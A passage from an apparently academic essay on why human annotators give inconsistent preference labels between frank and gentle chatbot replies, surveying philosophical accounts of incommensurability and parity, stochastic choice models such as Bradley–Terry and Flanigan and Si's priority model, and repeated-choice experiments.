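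Chang replies with a choice between a cup of sharp, pungent coffee and a cup of fragrant jasmine tea. A person may judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. It is odd to insist that one of the drinks tastes better to them but that they cannot find out which. For comparisons where people lack the authority they have over their own tastes, she imagines a committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and concludes, after long discussion, that neither has shown more talent. The members have positive evidence for that conclusion, and anyone who calls it mistaken must explain why careful judges so regularly make the same mistake.

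The reply is stronger for preferences than for facts about what is good. A person can easily not know which career would make them happier. It is harder to see how an annotator could prefer one of two short replies and be unable to detect that preference after full reflection, unless "preference" just means a tendency to choose one more often. In that minimal sense, choosing the frank answer six times in ten may be evidence of a preference that the annotator would not recognise as their own.

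### Perhaps "better" is vague

John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, and that hard choices are its borderline cases. On his view, it is neither true nor false that the frank reply is better than the gentle one, so there is no hidden fact to find. Broome calls this soft incommensurability. In hard incommensurability, it is false that either option is better. Espinoza (2008) contends in *The small improvement argument* that the argument cannot be used to distinguish the two kinds, and the annotator's three answers seem to fit either.

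This view is attractive partly because it is economical. Everybody already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness can explain hard choices, we don't need a more mysterious, "hard" kind of incommensurability. Broome's most influential argument goes further and tries to show that the hard kind is impossible. It rests on his "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.

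Suppose we improve the frank reply one word at a time, starting where it is false that either reply is better and ending where it is true that the frank one is. If "better" is vague, then for some versions in between it is neither true nor false that the frank reply is better, but it is false that the gentle one is. By the collapsing principle, the frank reply is better in all these versions. It would then become better at one exact word, which is not credible for a vague term like "better". Broome concludes that there is no range in which it is false that either reply is better, and that the whole middle stretch is vague.

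Most of the criticism concerns the collapsing principle. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's Argument against Value Incomparability*, calls it dubious, and Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, derives a contradiction from combining it with the claim that borderline cases exist. If Elson is right, either the principle is false or there are no borderline cases for it to apply to. Broome no longer relies on it alone. In the 2021 chapter he offers two general arguments, neither of which he thinks conclusive, and a third based on the connection between what is better and what one ought to do.

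Chang has a different objection, which is that hard comparisons leave something to argue about and ordinary borderline cases do not. Suppose Jack and Jill must each sort Herbert, a borderline case, as "bald" or "not bald". If they choose differently, they have nothing to argue about, and a coin toss would have done just as well. But if Jack decides that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill decides that he was not, they disagree, and each can offer reasons. Likewise, an annotator who picks the frank reply by tossing a coin seems to have left a real question unanswered. Chang concedes that there could be a special kind of vagueness whose borderline cases remain open to argument, but she thinks its defenders would have to explain it.

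### Incomparability, parity and unfinished conflict

Raz accepted the small-improvement argument and concluded that two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He also thought that refusing to compare is sometimes part of valuing a thing. Most people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz held that someone who weighed the money against the companionship would be incapable of that kind of companionship. He thought a choice between incomparable options can still be reasonable, because there are good reasons for each option and a person may act on either set.

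The marriage example may not show incomparability. Incomparability is symmetric, but people who would never sell a friendship for money might gladly spend money to get one. Chang takes this asymmetry as a sign that they rank friendship much higher than money. Her main objection, though, is that Raz assumes two things can only be better, worse or equally good. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par".

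To argue for parity, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. It seems incredible that replacing a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart with a slightly better one could make comparison impossible. If no slight improvement does this, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. The same argument could be made about the gentle reply by weakening it step by step until it only says "ask your doctor", which is clearly worse than the frank one.

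Arguments of this form are notorious because the same steps would prove that one grain of sand is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable" is itself vague and that Chang's argument only seems to work because of this vagueness. Chang anticipated this objection and replied that comparability doesn't come in degrees, but Elson finds the reply unsuccessful. Chang also limits her argument to cases in which a person can balance one consideration against another, so it doesn't apply when people compare options by a fixed rule, such as one that counts a state of affairs as better only if nobody is worse off in it.

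Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when a person can rationally prefer either one. On that account, an annotator who prefers frankness one week and gentleness the next need not have made a mistake either time.

Raz thinks that a hard choice rules out each of the ordinary rankings. On Isaac Levi's view, as Chang describes it, each ranking is still admissible because the person has not resolved the conflict between the considerations behind them. The main strength of Levi's view is that it fits the experience of being torn. Sartre's student could see a good case for going and a good case for staying, and further reflection might have settled the matter. Chang suspects that Levi's view is no different from ordinary incomparability. She may be right when there are only two options, since both views allow the person to choose either, but the two views differ when there are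 three.

### Preferences with several utility functions

Economists normally assume that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They call this assumption completeness. The small-improvement argument describes a person who violates it. One standard way to model such a person is to replace the single utility function with a set of functions, each giving a complete ranking. The person prefers A to B only if A has the higher utility on every function in the set. If A is higher on some and B on others, the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

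Suppose the prognosis annotator scores replies out of ten for honesty and for kindness. They are sure both matter but have never settled how much each does. One function gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, and the other reverses the weights. The clumsy sentence lowers the frank reply's score by half a point on each value. The last row shows a compromise reply that is neither very frank nor very kind.

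| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Utility, honesty weighted 0.7 | Utility, kindness weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Frank, with clumsy sentence | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Gentle | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The frank reply beats its clumsy copy on both functions, so the annotator prefers it. Neither frank version beats the gentle reply on both functions or loses to it on both. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The model also lets us calculate how large an improvement would settle the choice. Raising the frank reply's kindness score from 3 to 5 would not be enough, because the gentle reply would still be ahead by 6.5 to 5.9 on the function that favours kindness. Raising it to 6 would give the frank reply utilities of 7.4 and 6.6. The annotator would then prefer it, whereas someone indifferent between the frank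 and gentle replies would prefer the frank one after any improvement.

A single function cannot reproduce this. Averaging the two columns gives 5.5 for both the frank and gentle replies and 5.0 for the clumsy copy. The average keeps the annotator's real preference for the frank reply over its copy, but it also puts the gentle reply half a point above the copy, a preference the annotator doesn't have. Robert Aumann proved a general result in 1962. Under the usual assumptions about choices between lotteries, there is always a single function that preserves every preference of a chooser whose preferences are incomplete, but one can't tell from the function which of its rankings are real preferences. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a suitable set of functions represents the preferences exactly, including where they are missing.

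Under the rule that all functions must agree, one reply can beat another even if it does worse on one of the values. The reply that lists every way the patient may die might score 9 for honesty and 0 for kindness. Its utilities would then be 6.3 and 2.7, so the frank reply beats it on both functions even though the frank reply is less honest. A stricter rule would count a reply as better only if it did at least as well on each value, and would leave this pair unranked. Engineers who build systems with several objectives often list the options that no other option beats under the stricter rule. Wang warns against treating every choice between options on such a list as hard, because people clearly prefer one option in some pairs and are indifferent between the options in others.

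Under the stricter rule, the effect of a small improvement also depends on which part of an option it improves. In Chang's example, the pairs (10, 9) and (9, 10) represent two people's well-being and are unranked. Raising the first number of the second pair by one makes it (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). Raising its second number instead makes it (9, 11), which is still unranked against (10, 9). So a small improvement that settles a choice doesn't prove that the options were equally good before.

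The compromise reply beats the frank reply when kindness has the larger weight and the gentle reply when honesty does, so the annotator has no preference between it and either of them. But on either function, and on any mixture of the two, the frank reply or the gentle one is better than the compromise. Levi would therefore rule it out, because he requires an option to be best on at least one admissible ranking. Someone who requires only that no alternative be better on every admissible ranking may choose it. This disagreement never shows up in pairwise comparisons, because the compromise reply is the better of each pair on one of the functions.

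The formalism is neutral between most of the philosophical accounts. Broome could treat each utility function as one way of making "better" precise, and Levi could treat it as one ranking the annotator still considers admissible. A defender of the epistemic view could treat it as a guess about the single correct function. The three would disagree about what further thought might achieve.

### The case against a common currency

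Philosophers have mostly argued from imagined cases. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, draw on psychology to argue that everyday choices, such as those between apartments, cameras or jobs, are full of the same difficulty. Most models of decision-making assume that people convert everything they compare into one quantity, whether utility, happiness or expected emotion. Walasek and Brown deny that any such quantity exists. They use "incommensurable" to describe values rather than options, meaning that there is no higher scale on which to compare those values.

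Their example is a university that must choose between two applicants for a post. One has an h-index, a measure based on citations, of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The selectors can compare the applicants as researchers and as teachers. But if there is no further scale of "academic quality", nothing determines whether 22 more points of h-index are worth more or less than 3 more points of teaching, so the selectors have to pick one of the two values, research or teaching, and decide by that. They can still make trade-offs within a single value. For example, an applicant who is much more extraverted and slightly less conscientious than another may be the better teacher overall, because both traits contribute to teaching.

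Walasek and Brown admit that it is difficult to prove that a common currency doesn't exist. Instead, they try to show that findings which puzzle believers in one, such as preference reversals, are less surprising without it. They appeal in particular to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, which shows that when there are three or more options, no method of combining several voters' rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. If each value gives a person only a ranking, the values are like voters, and one person will be inconsistent for the same reason that an electorate is.

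This explains well why someone's choices among several options may fail to fit together. It doesn't explain why they would answer the same comparison differently on two days, because the theorem doesn't address whether people repeat their choices. But Walasek and Brown also suggest that the value a person decides by may depend on their goals, motivation or current state, all of which can change between the two days.

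The strong form of their claim is doubtful. If one applicant had an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 1, and the other had 61 and 9, hardly any committee would hesitate to choose the second. That looks like a trade-off between research and teaching. Walasek and Brown could answer that the committee treats 61 and 62 as the same and then decides on teaching alone, which requires no common scale. But it is hard to see how a committee would decide which differences are small enough to ignore without some rough sense of what they are worth. People may well have a common scale that is good enough for lopsided choices but not for closely matched ones.

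### From being torn to answering differently

None of this predicts that anyone will answer the same comparison two ways. Sartre's student had to choose only once, and the small-improvement argument shows only what the annotator does not prefer. An annotator who is forced to choose must still pick a reply, and incommensurability leaves open which one they will pick and whether they would pick it again next week. Economic models with incomplete preferences have the same limitation. Walasek and Brown complain that these models typically assume little can be said about choice in such cases.

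A torn person may even have reason to be consistent. Suppose someone gives up a career as a clarinettist for one in law, then gives up law for a slightly worse musical career. Each move is permissible if the two options are incommensurable, yet together they leave the person worse off than at the start. Broome proposes that choosing law over the original musical career also counts as choosing it over any worse one, and that the person should stand by that decision unless they are ready to disown it. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby give themselves a new reason to choose it again.

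Sticking with a career brings benefits that sticking with a choice between chatbot replies doesn't, and an annotator who sees the same pair weeks later, among many others, may not remember having chosen before. But they could still choose consistently by following a general rule, such as favoring honesty whenever it conflicts with kindness and neither clearly wins. They would then choose the frank reply ten times out of ten while remaining as torn as ever about the case itself, and their choices would look just like those of someone with a firm preference for frankness.

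The torn annotator's record depends on how they settle each choice. If they toss a coin each time, they will choose the frank reply about half the time. Those answers are random but not errors, since the annotator had no preference to depart from. If they instead follow whichever value is more vivid that day, the six frank answers and four gentle ones reflect how often each value was more vivid. Some models of choice make a similar assumption, for instance that the person acts on one utility function drawn at random from their set on each occasion. This is an extra claim about psychology, and someone could accept Raz's, Chang's or Levi's account of hard choices and still reject it.

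## Can a choice model represent value conflict?

In the simplest model of a person torn between values, each answer depends only on the value that is salient, or stands out in the person's mind, at that moment.

### One value at a time

Suppose honesty favours the frank reply by 3 points, kindness favours the gentle reply by 3, and honesty is salient 61% of the time. The annotator also slips occasionally, so the answer follows the logistic curve with β = 1, applied to the gap on the salient value. When honesty is salient, the annotator picks the frank reply with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 95.3%. When kindness is salient, the probability is 4.7%. Over many occasions,

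P(frank) = 0.61 × 0.953 + 0.39 × 0.047 = 0.60.

That matches the annotator's record of six in ten. About 93% of the gentle answers come from occasions when kindness was salient and the annotator answered accordingly, and the other 7% are slips.

This is a random utility model, in which a person draws a value for every option on each occasion and picks the option with the highest value. The draws don't have to scatter around one stable score. Here the annotator draws either honesty's values or kindness's values for the options, a Gumbel disturbance changes each value a little, and the annotator picks the option with the higher total. In Bhatia and Loomes's terms, switching between honesty and kindness is preference noise, and the slips caused by the disturbance are response noise.

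In Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, a person picks one aspect at random, with important aspects more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) derives this procedure from a random utility model in which the aspects themselves have random utilities, and shows that the multinomial logit, which is Luce's rule, is a special case of it.

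Someone who thinks an annotator is torn between values can still accept random utility models. The dispute is about what the randomness represents, and it is an old one. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a 1959 remark by Davidson and Marschak that one could interpret every inconsistency as indifference, which they expected would "probably make indifference all-pervasive". A 60% choice rate on a single pair is consistent with random error, value conflict or indifference.

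### What a small improvement does to the rate

The interpretations lead to different predictions when the frank reply improves slightly. Suppose a rewrite raises its honesty and kindness scores by 0.3 each. In the salient-value model, the gaps become 3.3 and −2.7, and the choice rate rises only from 60% to 61.3%. For an annotator with a near-tie, whose single score gap is 0.405 with β = 1, the same improvement raises the rate from 60% to 66.9%. This comparison is a statistical counterpart of the small-improvement argument.

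Heavy noise produces choice rates much like those produced by conflict here. A single gap of 2.03 with β = 0.2 also gives a rate of 60%, and the improvement raises it to 61.4%. The table extends the comparison to larger improvements.

| Improvement on both values | One salient value | Near-tie, β = 1 | Heavy noise, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.3 | 61.3% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
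| 1.5 | 67.4% | 87.1% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 96.8% | 73.2% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 99.8% | 83.3% |

The choice rates predicted by conflict and heavy noise stay within half a percentage point of each other until the improvement is large enough to remove most of the conflict. To tell the two apart before then, an experimenter has to estimate β from other pairs, ideally ones in which the same reply is both more honest and kinder. For example, one pair could match the frank reply with a brusque one that gives the wrong survival figures and is 3 points worse on both values. The annotator in the salient-value model picks the frank reply 95.3% of the time, while the annotator with heavy noise picks it only 64.6% of the time.

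The size of the improvement also affects how many answers the experimenter needs. Even if the experimenter knew the original 60% exactly, distinguishing 61.3% from 66.9% by the usual statistical standards would take more than five hundred answers to the improved pair. With an improvement of 1.5, it would take only thirty or forty.

How often the annotator chooses the frank reply also depends on which value improves. Making the reply even more honest can never raise the rate above 62.8% in this model, because the annotator ignores honesty whenever kindness is salient, but making it 3 points kinder raises the rate to 77.6%. An analyst who judged the importance of honesty by the effect of adding more of it would conclude that it hardly matters to the annotator, although the annotator decides 61% of the answers based on honesty.

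The salient-value model can also handle the clumsy copy of the frank reply, which Luce's rule and Case V could not. If the copy is 1 point worse than the frank reply on both values, the annotator picks the frank reply over the copy 73.1% of the time and the copy over the gentle reply 54.4% of the time. If each reply had a single score, the frank reply would have to beat the gentle reply at least 73.1% of the time, whatever β and the exact shape of the curve are. In the salient-value model, it does so only 60% of the time.

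### Flanigan and Si's two tallies

A person may also have both values in mind at once, and Flanigan and Si's separate tallies are meant for this case. The tallies come from "priorities", such as honesty or kindness. Each priority has a weight and a utility function that ranks whole decision rules. For an assistant, a decision rule specifies its reply to every possible message. The weights add up to 1.

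To compare two replies to one message, the model first asks of each priority how much its utility would change if the rule gave the frank reply here instead of the gentle one and stayed the same everywhere else. If the answer depends on what the rule does elsewhere, the person combines the answers across all possible rules, for instance by averaging them. This gives one gap per priority. Multiplying each gap by the priority's weight, the person adds the positive results to a tally for the frank reply and the negative ones, with the sign removed, to a tally for the gentle reply. Two further quantities follow:

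valence = tally for frank + tally for gentle,

decisiveness = tally for frank − tally for gentle.

Valence measures how much is at stake in the comparison, and decisiveness how far the reasons favour one side. Each has a threshold, τ_r for valence and τ_κ for decisiveness, and together they put the person in one of four latent states, which an observer can't see directly:

- If valence is below τ_r, the person is indifferent.
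- If valence is high enough and decisiveness is at least τ_κ times valence, they prefer the frank reply.
- If valence is high enough and decisiveness is at or below minus τ_κ times valence, they prefer the gentle reply.
- If valence is high enough and decisiveness lies between those limits, they are in conflict.

Suppose the prognosis annotator gives honesty and kindness equal weight. Honesty favours the frank reply by 0.88, kindness favours the gentle one by 0.72, and both thresholds are 0.25. The table also includes two other comparisons, one with a lightly reworded frank reply and one with an evasive reply that is barely kinder.

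| Frank reply against | Tally for | Tally against | Valence | Decisiveness | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle reply | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.08 | Conflict |
| Reworded frank reply | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Indifference |
| Evasive reply | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Prefers frank |

A model that uses only the difference between the tallies gives the same prediction for the first two rows. With β = 5, it predicts that the annotator picks the frank reply 60% of the time in both. If the annotator can also answer "torn" or "indifferent", with some noise in the answers, Flanigan and Si's model predicts entirely different answers for the two rows. Against the gentle reply, it predicts "frank" 35% of the time, "gentle" 20% and "torn" 45%. Against the reworded reply, it always predicts "indifferent", because it puts no noise on the boundary for that answer.

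In the earlier *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh and colleagues let people answer that they could not decide, but assumed that each person has one underlying utility function. Someone might be undecided, for example, because the utilities of two options are too close. That model does not represent conflict between separate values, whereas Flanigan and Si derive conflict from priorities that favour different options.

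The conflict state persists after a small improvement, as it should. Making the frank reply 0.1 better on both values raises its decisiveness to 0.18, still short of the 0.20 that a preference requires. But the same improvement also leaves the annotator indifferent between the frank reply and its reworded version, since valence rises only to 0.18. Philosophers use "indifference" for a state that any improvement would end. The indifference here is closer to not caring enough to have a view, and it differs from conflict in the amount at stake.

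A critic could also object that the model still has an exchange rate between values. The weights set how much honesty is worth in kindness, and adding up the weighted utilities would rank the frank reply slightly ahead. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that they treat all priorities as commensurable, and they do not represent values that people refuse to trade at all. They use the weighted total to measure how well a learner does, but do not claim that the person prefers whatever scores highest on it. Their annotator can settle lopsided trade-offs but gets stuck on close ones, and the most plausible version of Walasek and Brown's university committee does the same.

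### When two tallies become one score

Flanigan and Si also identify exactly when the separate tallies make no difference. They define a score-based random utility model as one that gives each output a single score and uses a fixed curve to turn the gap between two scores into a choice probability, as Bradley–Terry and Case V do. They prove that these models are equivalent to priority models in which both thresholds are zero and every priority is separable, meaning that its gap for one comparison does not depend on what the rule does elsewhere.

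The converse also holds. Given a set of scores, we can define a single priority that values a rule at the sum of the scores of all its outputs. Switching one output from gentle to frank changes this sum by the score gap, regardless of the other outputs. The priority is therefore separable, and its decisiveness equals that gap.

When the model instead starts from several separable priorities, honesty contributes +0.44 to the comparison and kindness −0.36. One tally adds up the positive contributions and the other the sizes of the negative ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives the net contribution, 0.08. If each reply's score is the weighted sum of its utilities under the priorities, the score gap is also 0.08. With zero thresholds, no comparison has too little valence to count and no range of decisiveness counts as conflict, so the choice probability depends only on this gap.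 Flanigan and Si also show that the two descriptions agree on the best rule, because with separable priorities one can change a rule one output at a time and add up the effects.

The theorem shows that Bradley–Terry and Case V cannot represent conflict, but it does not rule out every random utility model. The salient-value model is a random utility model that no set of scores can reproduce. The theorem also does not imply that a torn person who is forced to choose will deviate from Bradley–Terry. They might resolve each conflict in the proportions the logistic curve predicts, although Flanigan and Si also simulate people who toss a coin or follow their most important priority.

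### Values that concern the whole rule

The separability condition can fail even for a person who is never torn between values. Whether the assistant is honest with one patient doesn't depend on what it tells another. But an annotator might also want the assistant to be equally frank with young and old patients. By that standard, the better reply to an old patient is the one the assistant would give a young patient, and a single comparison doesn't show which reply that is.

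In Flanigan and Si's example, a person is asked how to divide two goods between a relative and a stranger. The person cares mostly about equality, with a weight of 0.9, and slightly about family, with a weight of 0.1. Equality favours giving the first good to the relative if the stranger gets the second, and to the stranger if the relative gets the second. These two cases cancel exactly, so only the family priority affects the person's choices about the first good, and the same happens for the second. A learner that assumes separable priorities will fit the choices perfectly and infer that the relative should get both goods. By the person's own priorities, giving the relative both goods has a weighted utility of 0.10, compared with 0.95 for giving each person one.

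Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels in this way on every comparison, no number of pairwise comparisons reveals its weight. In less extreme cases, the priority has some effect on the choices, but a learner may attribute that effect to something else. In some of these cases no set of scores fits the choices, and an analyst might then blame the misfit on a careless annotator.

### Mixing on purpose

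An annotator could also vary their answers deliberately. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2012) contrast this possibility with the usual explanations, that a person's preferences fluctuate or that they make mistakes. Their model, which builds on a 1985 suggestion by Mark Machina, assumes that the person has stable preferences over lotteries and counts every lottery they could create by choosing at random among the options as a further option. If they prefer one of those lotteries to any single option, they randomise to get it. Some experiments support this, since people change their answers even when they know a question is a repeat.

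In a special case of the model, the person holds several utility functions at once and judges each lottery by the least favourable one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply this to money, converting each lottery into a guaranteed sum of equal value. Replies about a prognosis have no price, so the example below compares utilities directly.

| Reply | Utility if honesty matters more | Utility if kindness matters more |
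|---|---|---|
| Frank | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Gentle | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Compromise | 5.5 | 5.5 |

When only the frank and gentle replies are available, each has a worst-case utility of 4.5. If the annotator picks the frank reply with probability p, the expected utilities under the two values are 4.5 + 1.8p and 7.2 − 2.7p. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.6, where both are 5.58. A cautious annotator therefore chooses the frank reply six times in ten. The salient-value model produces the same record of choices, but here the annotator always considers both values and mixes the answers because the values conflict.

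Telling this person apart from someone whose utilities fluctuate requires offering more than two replies. Random utility models satisfy a condition called regularity, which means that removing an option never makes any remaining option less likely to be chosen. This holds because if the frank reply is the best of three on some occasion, it is still the best after one of the others is removed.

The cautious annotator breaks this rule. When all three replies are available, they never choose the compromise, because its worst-case utility of 5.5 is less than the 5.58 they get by mixing the frank and gentle replies, and they choose the frank reply 60% of the time. Without the gentle reply to balance the frank one, any chance of choosing the frank reply lowers the worst-case utility below 5.5, so the annotator always chooses the compromise. Removing the gentle reply therefore reduces the frank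 reply's probability from 60% to zero.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone who has continuous preferences and randomises for reasons beyond indifference must violate regularity somewhere, so this result does not depend on the particular numbers used. To rule out indifference, they require that the person still randomises between two options after either becomes slightly worse, which is close to the small-improvement test.

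Ordinary reward-model data cannot show violations of regularity, the condition that removing an option never lowers the probability of choosing any that remain. Annotators choose between two replies, and removing one leaves a single reply that they choose with certainty, so its probability cannot fall.

Even the logistic curve can describe deliberate mixing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss a different model by Fudenberg and co-workers, in which people maximise expected utility minus a cost that depends on the choice probabilities. Extreme probabilities are costly, so people have a reason to mix, although this model does satisfy regularity. For a pair with scores s₁ and s₂, one possible version has the person choose p to maximise

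ps₁ + (1 − p)s₂ − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives s₁ − s₂ = ln[p / (1 − p)], which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The weak point in applying the hedging account to annotators is the assumption that they mean to hedge. Mixing answers helps if the annotator cares about the overall result, for instance because they expect divided labels to produce an assistant that is sometimes frank and sometimes gentle. Someone working through hundreds of comparisons is unlikely to think that far ahead about each one. A person may also vary their answers just to try something else. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, treat such experimentation as separate from indifference and indecisiveness, and develop methods for identifying when a model of random choice could reflect each of the three.

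### Hard comparisons with one true ranking

The strongest rival to the conflict reading accepts that comparisons between values cause inconsistency but denies that the person lacks a preference. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that every option has a true value and that people see only noisily which of two values is higher. The noise depends on how much the options trade off against each other. Shubatt and Yang measure this with a ratio:

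ratio = |difference in total value| / (sum of the absolute differences in value on each attribute).

If one option is at least as good on every attribute, the numerator equals the denominator and the ratio is 1, its maximum. If large advantages nearly cancel large drawbacks, the ratio is close to zero and the person is almost guessing. In their preferred formula, the probability of choosing the better option is

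G = (1 − k) − (0.5 − k)(1 − ratio)^γ,

where k is the error rate when there is no trade-off at all and γ controls the shape of the curve.

Suppose honesty favours the frank reply by 6.8 and kindness favours the gentle one by 3.2. The frank reply is truly better by 3.6, and the ratio of this net advantage to the sum of the two differences is 3.6 / 10 = 0.36. With k = 0 and γ = 0.5, as in Shubatt and Yang's simulations, the annotator picks the frank reply 1 − 0.5 × √0.64 = 60% of the time. In this model, the 40% of choices that go to the gentle reply are mistakes.

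This model passes the tests that ruled out heavy noise. Improving the frank reply by 0.3 on both values raises the ratio to 0.42 but the choice rate only to 61.9%, close to the salient-value model's 61.3%. Yet the annotator never picks the clumsy copy over the original, because that comparison involves no trade-off. An experimenter who estimated β from such easy pairs would find very little noise and might wrongly conclude that the annotator has no settled preference between frank and gentle.

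The resemblance to Flanigan and Si's model is even closer. With separable priorities, the numerator of the ratio is the size of Flanigan and Si's decisiveness, and the denominator is their valence. Flanigan and Si say that a person is in conflict when this ratio falls below τ_κ and enough is at stake, whereas Shubatt and Yang say that a low ratio makes a true preference hard to see.

Shubatt and Yang have evidence that difficulty alone makes people inconsistent. In one experiment, participants chose phone plans for an imaginary customer and could earn more by saving the customer money. They knew the customer's budget and data use, so they could calculate each plan's total cost from its monthly fee and data charges, and every comparison had a correct answer. When a comparison appeared twice, people contradicted themselves about 5% of the time if one plan was better in almost every respect,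 and more than four times as often if the trade-offs were sharpest. This pattern held after controlling for the difference in total cost.

These participants could hardly have been torn between values of their own, so trade-offs can produce inconsistent answers without any value conflict. But the experiment gave participants the exchange rates, and nobody gives annotators one for honesty and kindness. Shubatt and Yang mention that people may be unsure how much different features matter. If an annotator has a true weighting but struggles to apply it, the inconsistency is still a kind of error. If the annotator has no such weighting, the model's "true value" refers to nothing, even if the formula fits the choices well.

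Choice rates between pairs may not be enough to distinguish random error from value conflict. He and Natenzon (2024) study a similar rule that measures dissimilarity in another way, and show that where it overlaps with random utility models, it is equivalent to random weights on the attributes. For example, in the earlier case the frank reply scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and the gentle one scores the reverse. Suppose the weight on honesty varies normally around 0.525 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining weight is on kindness. The frank reply's lead then has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is ahead 60% of the time. A second analyst could explain the same rate by saying that the weight is always 0.525, the true lead is always 0.25, and the difficulty of the comparison adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. If a reply is compared with a clumsy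 copy that is half a point worse on both values, its lead is 0.5 whatever the weights are, so neither analyst expects any inconsistency.

Larger sets of options give more information, but a violation of regularity would not by itself indicate deliberate mixing. Suppose an annotator in Shubatt and Yang's model can't compare the frank and gentle replies at all, so they choose each half the time. They then also see a clumsy version of the gentle reply, which they know is worse than the gentle reply itself. If they initially thought any value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each reply, they now expect the gentle reply to be worth 2/3 and the frank one only 1/2, so they choose the gentle reply every time.

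One pattern in the annotator's choices within pairs would be evidence against a single true ranking. Suppose the annotator also cares about brevity, and consider the reply that only refers the patient to the oncologist.

| Salient value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Frank | Gentle | Referral |
| Kindness | Gentle | Referral | Frank |
| Brevity | Referral | Frank | Gentle |

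If each value is salient a third of the time and the annotator makes no slips, they prefer frank to gentle, gentle to referral, and referral to frank, each two times in three. Neither Bradley–Terry nor Shubatt and Yang's model allows such a circle, because in both the better option in a pair wins more often than not. A circle would not prove that the salient value was shifting, since Flanigan and Si point out that priorities about the whole rule can produce circles too. An experimenter would also need around seventy answers to each pair to be reasonably confident that the majorities were not due to chance. If honesty and kindness were the only values and the annotator made no slips, the circle could not arise, because the annotator's majority choices would follow whichever value was salient more often.

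## What do repeated judgments show about the cause?

Economists have run many of the experiments in which people face the same choice several times, usually between two lotteries. Lotteries don't involve honesty or kindness, but choosing between them can still involve a conflict between things most people want, such as a good chance of a large prize and protection against winning almost nothing. Researchers can then test whether people switch because the lotteries are close in value or because of this conflict. Other researchers have repeated choices between snacks and between kidney patients, and a few have studied repeated ratings of chatbot replies.

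### Switching on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether people switch their choices deliberately. Their 80 students chose between lotteries that each paid one of four equally likely prizes, in tokens worth five cents each. In one part of the experiment, the students saw each of ten pairs three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row and knew about the repetition in advance. The researchers paid for only one randomly chosen round across these two parts, so nobody could collect winnings from both lotteries in a pair.

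When the repeats were hidden, 90% of the students switched their choice on at least one pair. When the researchers announced the repeats, 71% still did. Forgetting can't explain a switch between announced repeats, and new deliberation seems unlikely. The median student took 7 seconds over a hard pair the first time and only 2 seconds the second and third times, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students for their reasons. Of 52 who had switched between announced repeats, 41 said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or spread the risk. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake.

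Deliberate hedging counts against random error as the cause, because an answer given on purpose isn't a slip. It fits value conflict fairly well, since people hedge between options that are good in different ways, as in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model of deliberate randomisation. But the argument depends on Agranov and Ortoleva's assumption that a person's fluctuating preferences stay fixed while the same question appears three times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't rule out preferences that change from one question to the next.

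They also tested a moral choice. 57 students could give $13 each to themselves and two other people, or take $17, give $27 to one of the others and leave the last person with $1. The first option is equal, but the second pays more in total and more to the student. Over three announced repeats, 42% of the students switched. So did half of a group of 26 who chose between lotteries with ten times the usual stakes, and 34% of 47 students who chose between more money now and more money in two weeks. A conflict over fairness therefore didn't produce noticeably more switching than a conflict over risk or patience, although each rate comes from a single pair of options.

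### Closeness to indifference

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, think most inconsistency has a simpler cause. The closer two options are in value to a person, the more often they contradict an earlier answer and the longer each answer takes, which is called a strength-of-preference effect. Psychologists have found the same pattern when people judge the lengths of lines or the brightness of lights. Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry formula both assume this pattern.

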